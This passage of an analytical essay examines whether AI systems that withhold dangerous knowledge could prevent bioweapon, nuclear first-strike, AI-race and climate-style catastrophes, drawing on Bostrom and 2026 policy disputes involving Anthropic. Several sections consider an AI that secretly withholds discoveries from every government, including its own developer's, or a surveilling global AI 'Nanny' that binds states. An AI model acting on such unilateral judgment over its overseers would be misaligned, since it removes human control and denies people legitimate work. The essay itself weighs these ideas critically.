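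American companies began screening orders voluntarily after scientists made a virus from chemicals in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). But checks cost money, and a company that skips them can win the customers that others turn away. Gammack therefore wants the government to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June supporting the same thing (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Their companies have the most control over AI refusals, and they evidently don't want to depend on refusals alone.

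On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that partly addresses this. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New ones will have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

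The rules exempt privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, which leaves a gap because a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. NTI says suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the rules to the whole American market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) says American rules might also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

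*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, quotes some specialists who gave it qualified support. Kevin Esvelt said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, though he found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it doesn't apply to machines already in use, and that people can obtain or alter dangerous organisms without ordering DNA at all. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, if he was the scientist the FBI identified, would have had no reason to order any. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics.

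AI also makes screening harder, because a system that checks for resemblance to known threats may miss a new design that does the same harm. In October a federal standard began to require suppliers to judge sequences by what they do, but Ram reports that the government hadn't yet issued the promised guidance on how. Screening and gatekeeping therefore depend on each other to some extent. A supplier can stop a buyer who has the knowledge, but only if it recognizes the danger, and an AI that refuses to disguise threats keeps them recognizable for longer.

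The new policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and by then downloadable models may well explain much of what the best public models refuse to explain today.

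## States that gain from striking first

The dangerous actors in Type-2a ("safe first strike") vulnerabilities are usually states, which typically already know how to build their weapons. An AI that refuses to explain weapons therefore affects them much less than it affects a lone attacker, though it might still affect which weapons people invent.

### How fear can start a war

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. According to Bostrom, both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s, and nuclear strategists widely believe this made the Cold War more stable. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on attacking first in a crisis.

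Protecting the weapons was difficult. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a state with enough of these missiles could threaten to destroy the other side's weapons. Submarines seemed the best answer, because few people thought an attacker could find and sink them all at once.

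This protection fails in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, where missile submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are more fragile than in reality, and the victim cannot detect a launch in time to fire back.

A simple example shows how this could lead to war. Suppose striking first costs a state 10, mainly through fallout and economic collapse, while being struck costs it 100. Peace costs nothing. If the state waits, and the chance that its rival will attack is $p$, its expected cost is $100p$. Striking first is cheaper when

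$$100p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.1$$

So the state strikes once it puts the chance of being attacked above 10 per cent, even if it would much prefer peace.

Fear alone can push the estimate past that point. Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive, which is too low to justify an attack, and a 6 per cent chance that a peaceful rival would attack out of fear. The total chance of being attacked is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.06$, or about 10.7 per cent, and striking first now has the smaller expected loss. The rival may be making the same calculation, so each side has good reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

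A secure second strike breaks this cycle by making a first strike about as harmful to the attacker as being struck. If the harm is 100 in both cases, attacking is no better than waiting, however frightened a government is. In a real crisis, 10 per cent would not be an unreasonable estimate of the chance of a surprise attack. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If a Soviet surprise attack made up even a third of that risk, its chance was above 10 per cent. However, some prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger of nuclear war has always been very low.

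When both sides already have the weapons, an AI that refuses to answer questions about them changes neither the 10 nor the 100. Refusing could even raise $p$, because governments often feel safer when they can check what a rival is doing, and the technology that finds hidden missiles also helps inspectors verify a treaty. A gatekeeper that refused all work on finding weapons would therefore hinder arms control as well as war planning.

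### States have other sources

Withholding dangerous knowledge prevents harm only if the harmful actor can't get it elsewhere in time and can't overrule the gatekeeper. Powerful states can usually do both.

The Soviet Union had its own laboratories as well as spies, so by Bostrom's account perfect secrecy about the atomic bomb would have extended the American monopoly only from four years to five or six. The Americans had also revealed at Hiroshima that a bomb could work.

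A delay of a year or two is valuable if governments use it to reach an agreement. Most Manhattan Project scientists favored proposals such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, but by then they had little say in policy. The plan failed well before the first Soviet atomic test. When the threat is a lone attacker, a delay gives potential victims time to develop vaccines or repair software. Between states, the equivalent defense is often a treaty, which governments have to negotiate.

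An AI developer's lead may be much shorter. Amodei thinks Chinese models usually trail American ones by six to 12 months. A state can also hire scientists, steal a model's weights or train its own model instead of tricking another country's AI into helping.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can replace a domestic gatekeeper or try to force it to cooperate. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to do both to Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov's limits as looser than the public model's. For example, the Pentagon could use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. The remaining limits were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of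 enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors and would never let them hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

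Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work.

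Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

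If the September ruling stands, it will be a problem for any AI that might refuse its own government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority required no evidence of malice, only that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. A developer that deliberately built an AI to withhold dangerous science from the military would fit that description at least as well.

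The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use an AI, not about secret knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about gatekeeping. It also shows that a company can refuse, since the Pentagon never carried out its threat to compel supply and one court protected Anthropic from punishment. But both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers. A refusal like this keeps a capability from a government only if every other capable supplier also refuses.

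### Switching a model off by letter

In June 2026 the US government did the opposite and made Anthropic withhold more. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

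The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had reported. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The legal basis was probably a power to tell individual companies privately that they need an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department often uses this power to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but had never used it so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies didn't formally review the decision, and that a senior official said the law didn't require them to.

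Access returned in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department allowed American agencies and some major American companies to use Mythos 5 in late June. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations and that Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models.

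This is the clearest case so far of a state enforcing restrictions on an AI, and it worked within hours. It also shows that the state can exempt itself. In February one part of the American government punished Anthropic for restricting its AI too much, and in June another part ordered it to restrict its AI more. Both times, officials wanted to set the limits themselves.

A government has much less control over AI developed abroad. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones. An American order that stops Beijing from using Claude can't make a Chinese model refuse a request from the Chinese navy.

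### Withholding the discovery that makes a first strike safe

The case for withholding is stronger before anyone has the dangerous technology. For example, an AI might see that a line of research would lead to reliable tracking of missile submarines and decline to pursue it. If nobody else makes the discovery, a state that strikes first still faces the same risk of retaliation from those submarines. The AI has prevented a Type-2a vulnerability without needing to persuade or restrain any government.

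Keeping submarine tracking even slightly unreliable could help a great deal. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and one survivor is enough to raise the attacker's loss from 10 to 100. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, it has about a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten, and its expected loss from striking first is about 19. If the chance of finding each submarine is 95 per cent, the chance of finding all ten is only 60 per cent, and the expected loss is about 46. Striking first would then give the attacker a lower expected loss only if it put the chance of being attacked above 46 per cent, rather than 19 per cent.

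The chances probably wouldn't be independent, since a method that reveals one submarine might reveal them all. But the calculation suggests that a gatekeeper could do some good just by slowing improvements in tracking.

The United States may once have come close to this capability. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for part of the Cold War, the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. If so, a major part of the Soviet second-strike force was less secure than most people believed, yet this technical advantage didn't lead the United States to attack. The remaining Soviet missiles may have been enough to deter it, or American leaders may not have been frightened enough to strike first.

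A gatekeeper could prevent such an advantage only if its developer had a long lead over every rival. Navies usually take more than a decade to design and build a new class of submarine, so a lead of six to 12 months would give them little time to adapt. The advantage may also come from progress in several fields rather than one secret discovery. Bostrom cites research suggesting that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones are already weakening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. Many of these advances have peaceful uses, and a gatekeeper that refused to help with any of them would hold back much ordinary science.

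A company acting as gatekeeper would also need to apply the same limits to every state, including its own, which is hard if it wants its government as a customer. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic promptly worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. This was reasonable for disease experts, but a navy could argue just as plausibly that it needs to study submarine tracking to protect its own submarines.

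Finally, the restriction would work only if nobody were racing to build an AI without it. If one AI is known to avoid research on submarine tracking, a suspicious government has a reason to build another that doesn't. Michael Nielsen doubts that national militaries would accept a sanitized AI. An order Hegseth gave in January 2026 lends his view some support, since it told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

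These requirements are easier to meet for states that can't build a leading AI themselves. Suppose, for simplicity, that all nine nuclear states relied on submarines for a second strike. If all nine learned to track submarines, all 36 pairs of states would be unstable. If only two learned, only the 15 pairs that include at least one of them would be unstable. A gatekeeper might therefore limit the damage without stopping the most advanced states. The benefit would last only until the other seven obtained a capable enough model of their own, perhaps by downloading one.

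### When withholding makes matters worse

An AI gatekeeper that exempts one government could give that government a monopoly on dangerous knowledge. The table shows how the losses in the earlier example change when state A, state B or both can find the other's submarines.

| Who can find the other's submarines | Cost to A of striking first | Cost to B of striking first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
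| Neither | 100 | 100 | Neither side gains by attacking |
| A only | 10 | 100 | A can attack cheaply, and B fears it will |
| Both | 10 | 10 | Each fears that the other will go first |

If only A has the capability, B can't save itself by attacking, but it can try to make sure its missiles leave the ground before A destroys them, for example by launching at the first sign of an attack or by letting more officers give the order. Both measures make a mistaken launch more likely. If A comes to believe that B's chance of launching by mistake is above 10 per cent, A gains a reason to strike first.

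A monopoly doesn't have to end in war. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons for four years and didn't use them against the Soviet Union. One state that can safely strike first may also be less dangerous than two that fear each other. But it is more dangerous than having no such state, which is what withholding the discovery was supposed to achieve.

Even if the AI tells nobody, rivals may suspect that it has told its own government. Suppose state B sees a 30 per cent chance that state A secretly has the capability, and a 40 per cent chance that A would use it in the next crisis if it did. B then puts the chance of an attack at 12 per cent. If an attack would do B 100 units of harm, B's expected loss from waiting is 12. If sabotaging the data centers where it thinks A's AI is working would remove the danger and do B only 10 units of harm, B might decide to do it, even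 though the AI may have discovered nothing.

Openness would calm these fears, but it is hard to combine with secrecy. To show that its AI hasn't shared a discovery, A would have to let B's inspectors examine the AI and the government's dealings with it. The inspectors might then learn the discovery themselves, but if A refuses, it looks guilty.

Governments already have trouble judging what their rivals can get from AI. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a report that Washington imposed the June controls partly because it feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report came from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised this with it. Outsiders also can't read the rules that now govern American models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that the Trump administration hasn't published its framework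 for advanced AI, and that it's unclear whether developers may share models with other governments.

### The race to superintelligence

A race to build superintelligence could itself be a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom suggests that competition might force the leading developer to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone more reckless. The disaster would be an accident, but rivalry would have led the developers to take the risk, as with a dangerous weapons test in wartime.

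The decision resembles the one in the first-strike example. Suppose a developer thinks its own launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. If it waits, the rival launches with probability $q$. Launching first seems safer when

$$0.20\,q > 0.10, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.5$$

So a developer that cares only about safety will launch if it thinks its rival probably will. Each developer may believe it is the more careful one, and at least one must be wrong. If another year of work would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, both would be better off waiting, but neither can safely wait alone. Any desire for profit or power makes them launch even sooner.

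A gatekeeper could withhold knowledge of how to build better AI. Fable 5 already gives less useful help to people trying to build a competitor. But this restriction slows outsiders while the developer's own researchers carry on, so it lengthens the developer's lead without making it more careful. To slow the race, developers would have to stop using their own best models to build better ones.

Several proposals in 2026 came close to this. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants outside testing and wants the government to be able to block risky training, though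 he opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when safeguards are adequate.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs one of the leading companies, but the proposed wait would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including his own. OpenAI wanted to measure a model's ability by how well it predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A measure that is easy to game is a serious problem for any agreement between rivals, since each would need to be sure the other wasn't cheating.

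The most difficult objection is that foreign developers might not slow down. Bostrom doubts that one actor's caution would help much against a Type-2a vulnerability. If American companies waited 75 days before each new generation of models and their Chinese rivals never waited, a lead of six to 12 months would last two to five generations. It might last longer, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. Giving up part of the lead is worthwhile if the delay really improves safety, but the Americans could do this only a few times before they needed an agreement with China.

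Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model suggests that one company can achieve little by delaying alone. The company continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the decision would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

### A gatekeeper powerful enough to bind states

To prevent Type-2a disasters reliably, a gatekeeper would have to bind every state, including its developer's own. It would need information about what laboratories and data centers in other countries were doing, and somebody would have to intervene if one of them began building an unrestricted AI. An institution that could do all this would overrule states on their most vital security interests, which is what Bostrom calls global governance.

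Global governance this strong could also dismantle the weapons, which is why Bostrom thinks it would make "safe first strike" trivial to solve. Withholding knowledge might still make cheating harder, but inspectors would be the main safeguard. An AI gatekeeper was attractive because it seemed much cheaper and less intrusive than world government, but for Type-2a vulnerabilities it would be fully reliable only as part of one.

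Some writers have embraced this conclusion. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that people might build an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would protect humanity from dangerous technologies and hold back other AIs until somebody had solved the safety problems. Unlike an AI that only refuses requests, the Nanny could stop a government from going to another source, but it would have to watch the whole world and be able to act on what it saw.

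Goertzel wanted the Nanny to give up control within 200 years. Bostrom's broader idea of a singleton has no time limit. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can control its domain and permanently prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI, or even a set of shared rules with effective enforcement. It could also be limited to a few tasks, such as enforcing a treaty against first strikes. A gatekeeper that bound every state would be at least a narrow singleton.

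One objection is that a company should not hold such power. After the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The principle is a good one, whatever one thinks of the designation, because voters can remove a president but not the people who decide what an AI will refuse. Amodei himself accepted in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

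Giving one government the power is hardly safer. Bostrom notes that a dominant enough superpower could, in theory, stabilize a vulnerable world by imposing its will on others. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* argues that American export controls already give officials wide discretion over technology. Earlier administrations used that discretion to pursue American technological dominance, and the present one uses it to punish companies it dislikes. Such a government would be tempted to control a gatekeeper's list of forbidden knowledge, because it could then add political subjects to the scientific ones.

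A world authority could be worse still if the wrong people captured it. Bostrom calls this a single point of failure, since no rival country would remain as an example of a better way to live. He also considers rulers who kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today that would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy, but AI police could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the lost workers. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who agrees should accept a fairly high risk of war to avoid such a permanent gatekeeper.

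Sharing control of the gatekeeper would reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems so that they work only when several independent parties give permission, and a gatekeeper could release withheld knowledge on the same terms. Suppose five governments must all approve a release, each decides independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to misuse a discovery. The chance that all five agree to misuse it is about 0.03 per cent. But if each would approve a beneficial release 80 per cent of the time, all five would approve it only 33 per cent of the time. Shared control would withhold many useful discoveries along with the dangerous ones. It would also reassure rivals, because no government could obtain a secret weapon from the AI by itself.

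The governments would still have to agree to the arrangement and stop building unrestricted AIs of their own. Bostrom warns that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay international agreements for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

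## Harm that builds up from many people's ordinary choices

In a Type-2b ("worse global warming") disaster, many people each do something slightly damaging because they benefit from it. They act without malice and without the fear that leads states to consider striking first. An AI gatekeeper has little to withhold from them, since they usually know how to do the damage already and often know that it is harmful. The gatekeeper might achieve more by preventing harmful practices from being invented.

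### Why everyone acts and everyone loses

Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on people other than the person who causes it. Suppose an act earns the person who does it $100 and causes $1,000 of damage, spread evenly over eight billion people. That person's own share of the damage, in dollars, is

$$\frac{1000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000000125$$

Acting leaves a person almost exactly $100 better off than not acting, whatever anyone else does. But if everyone acts once, each person gains $100 and suffers $1,000 of damage.

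| Share of people who act | Result for someone who acts | Result for someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | $100 gain | No change |
| 10% | No change | $100 loss |
| 50% | $400 loss | $500 loss |
| Almost everybody | $900 loss | $1,000 loss |

Once more than a tenth of people act, even those who act are worse off than if nobody had. They still have no selfish reason to stop, because each would lose $100 and save almost nothing. Someone who valued a stranger's dollar at more than a tenth of his own would not act, because the act does ten times as much damage as it earns.

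Bostrom uses a similar model to ask how much temptation people would resist. He imagines an act, available to almost everyone, that saves a person a fraction $X$ of a year's income. If half the world's population does it, civilization is devastated. When $X$ is zero, few people do it. As $X$ rises, more people do, and at some value half the population does.

Bostrom thinks that value may be below 1 per cent, which is $300 for someone who earns $30,000 a year. His evidence is how little most people give to global charity. He allows that this comparison may be too pessimistic, because people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to relieve one. On the other hand, people can correctly tell themselves that their own choice will almost certainly not decide whether half the world acts.

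Making people more altruistic would help less than one might hope. If altruism doubled, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent to tempt half the world, this would prevent disaster only when the act saved between 1 and 2 per cent of income. Above 2 per cent, half the world would still give in. Suppose the saving could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of income, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that it falls in the narrow band where doubling altruism helps is

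$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{2} \approx 15\%$$

### People who know the damage and still do it

An AI that withholds knowledge prevents harm only if the people who would cause the harm lack that knowledge. Nobody needs an AI to explain how to burn petrol or coal, and most people who burn them have heard what this does to the climate. Almost every government joined the Paris Agreement in 2015 to limit warming, but ten years later carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were 10 per cent higher, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025).

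Prices seem to change behavior more than information does. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, though the range of uncertainty includes a small rise. One cause is lower oil use, probably a short-term response to the energy shock from the Iran conflict. Drivers in India and Japan knew as much about the climate as anyone else, but both countries fix the price of road fuel, so drivers didn't pay the higher oil price and the shock didn't directly reduce emissions from road transport there.

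Fossil fuels show how a Type-2b vulnerability works, but such a vulnerability could probably be worse. The UN Environment Programme expects warming of 2.8 degrees Celsius by 2100 under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Bostrom imagines warming of 15 or 20 degrees. He also says the problem could have been worse in other ways, for example if fossil fuels had been more plentiful, if clean energy had cost more, or if temperatures had jumped suddenly after a long build-up that seemed harmless. An AI that found a much cheaper way to extract oil would bring the real world somewhat closer to these scenarios, so a gatekeeper could do a little good by not looking for one.

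Hiding knowledge of the *damage* would make things worse, because voters are unlikely to support a law against a danger they haven't heard of. Explaining what coal does to the climate also gives nobody a new way to cause harm, whereas warning about an easily made bomb could.

### Refusing requests that are almost harmless

A refusal is easiest to defend when a single answer could kill many people, but in a Type-2b case a single answer does almost nothing. An AI would look ridiculous if it refused to help someone tune a diesel engine in order to protect civilization. The UN report estimates that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raise peak warming by about 0.1 degrees. At that rate, the average person's fossil emissions, about 4.7 tonnes a year, add a little over two trillionths of a degree.

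The AI is in a different position from the driver, though, because it applies one policy to all its users. Suppose a billion of them ask for help with the act that earns $100 and does $1,000 of damage. If none could do it without the AI, refusing would cost them $100 billion and prevent $1 trillion of damage.

But most users could do the act without this AI's help. If 99 per cent did it anyway, perhaps with another AI's help, refusing would prevent only $10 billion of damage and cost the remaining 1 per cent $1 billion in lost earnings. The net benefit would be $9 billion, and inconvenience equivalent to a loss of about $9 for each of the other 990 million users would cancel it.

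The developer also has little incentive to refuse, because it alone would lose customers while the whole world shared the benefit. Nielsen observes that many aspects of safety are collective-action problems of this kind, which markets handle poorly. He mentions economists' standard remedy, a tax on the harmful activity (a Pigouvian tax). In the example, any tax above $100 would stop the act. A legislature can impose such a tax on everybody, including people who never use an AI, and voters can remove the legislators if they dislike it. A company that refused to help with lawful driving or farming would restrict only its own users, and the public could not vote out its managers.

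### Withholding a profitable invention

Withholding knowledge looks more promising before a practice exists, when no workers or customers depend on it. Bostrom imagines a scenario based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and are also very powerful greenhouse gases. In his scenario, CFCs are useful to industry on a far greater scale than they were in reality, and their effects on the climate are dramatic but delayed.

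He finds this more plausible than a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In the Cambrian period, over 480 million years ago, the air contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as today, so a climate that sensitive might have prevented complex life from evolving. There is no similar reassurance about a chemical that hardly occurs in nature.

Suppose an AI discovers a compound like this while looking for a better coolant, keeps it secret and recommends the next best one. If nobody else discovers the harmful compound, the AI has prevented a disaster without a treaty, a tax or a police force.

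To make that decision well, the AI would need to forecast how much of the compound the world would eventually use. A kilogram might do no detectable harm, while a hundred million tonnes could be catastrophic. The history of real CFCs suggests how hard this forecast would have been. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs in the late 1920s as refrigerants that were safer in a kitchen than the toxic or flammable gases they replaced. More than 40 years later, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Nielsen points out that the inventors of CFCs and leaded gasoline meant well, and that early critics of such products made little progress because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute.

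Experts have misjudged total use even of chemicals they knew to be dangerous. The treaty that phased out CFCs exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Its drafters expected this use to decline and only 0.5 per cent of the material to escape. Instead, use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been with steady use and the expected leak rate. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at current rates these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

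A superintelligent AI might understand the chemistry far better than Midgley did, but forecasting the harm also means forecasting prices, fashions and later inventions. If the AI waits for better evidence, an industry may grow up around the product in the meantime. David Collingridge, whom Bostrom cites, described this dilemma in 1980, noting that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

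The gatekeeper would also have to be willing to deny everybody a useful product. Suppose the coolant would be worth $50 a year to each of four billion people. Withholding it for ten years would cost them $2 trillion. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes a halving of world output for a decade, which would cost about $500 trillion. Withholding the coolant is therefore worthwhile if it removes a risk of devastation greater than 0.4 per cent. But if only one in a thousand such products is dangerous and the AI can't tell which, withholding them all would cost $2,000 trillion, four times the loss it would prevent, and nobody would know what they had missed.

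Finally, gatekeeping would work only if no one else made the same invention, which is unlikely when the invention is profitable. Far more people look for better coolants than for ways to destroy the world. If five other laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of finding the compound in any year, the chance that all five fail to find it within three years is $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5 per cent.

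It may therefore be better for the AI to reveal the compound and explain the danger. Publishing the recipe for an easily made weapon could cause a disaster within days, but a coolant does serious harm only after companies have built factories and sold it for years, so governments have time to ban it. The developer could also patent the compound and refuse to license it, which would delay rivals without secrecy, though many governments can override a patent holder. But a ban would rest on a forecast of damage nobody could yet see. Bostrom warns that when people can still deny a danger, the time for action may pass before everyone accepts that it exists. Secrecy is most useful if the AI is right about the danger and governments wouldn't believe its warning.

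Some Type-2b dangers come from inventions that honest people have little use for. Bostrom mentions a clever financial mechanism, perhaps based on cryptocurrency, that would make criminal enterprises much easier to expand. An AI could withhold such a mechanism with little harm to honest people, but criminals would have a strong incentive to invent it themselves.

### How governments dealt with CFCs

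Governments stopped nearly all production of CFCs without hiding how to make them. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) from WMO, the UN's weather agency. The treaty gave developing countries more time to comply than rich ones. WMO says the treaty has ended more than 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the chemicals it controls.

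The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals take decades to break down. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that it would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates may change, since the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page. The Antarctic ozone hole in 2026 was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds. A NASA scientist told ABC Audio that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

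A scientist quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) said that if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s, they would have almost entirely destroyed the ozone layer by the middle of this century. It is unclear whether that would have met Bostrom's definition of devastation, but it may be the closest humanity has come to a Type-2b disaster.

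Because the recipe is public, somebody can always start production again. Scientists discovered that this had happened when they detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, coming mainly from factories in northeastern China. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says these emissions have fallen sharply since 2018. An AI's refusal would have made no difference, because the violators already knew how to make the chemical. Air measurements exposed them, and the treaty gave other countries grounds to complain.

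### Why greenhouse gases are harder

The record on greenhouse gases is much worse. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, a difference too small to show that emissions have peaked. Emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot of the 1.5-degree target as small as possible, but countries' latest pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade and 124 increased them.

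Bostrom's $X$ helps explain the difference. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, and companies found substitutes, so giving up CFCs probably cost most people far less than 1 per cent of their income. Fossil fuels provide much of the world's electricity, transport and heating, so giving them up quickly would cost many people much more.

Countries, like individuals, are tempted to keep emitting because each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the rest. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). No gatekeeper could have prevented this by withholding knowledge from the American government, which has some of the world's best climate scientists.

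Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, slowed to an average of 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, from 1.7 per cent in the decade before. CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while still growing, up from 22 in the previous decade. It also expects the emissions avoided through solar power, wind power and electric vehicles to grow by about half a billion tonnes in 2026, enough to offset about two thirds of the growth from rising demand.

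### Helping people stop

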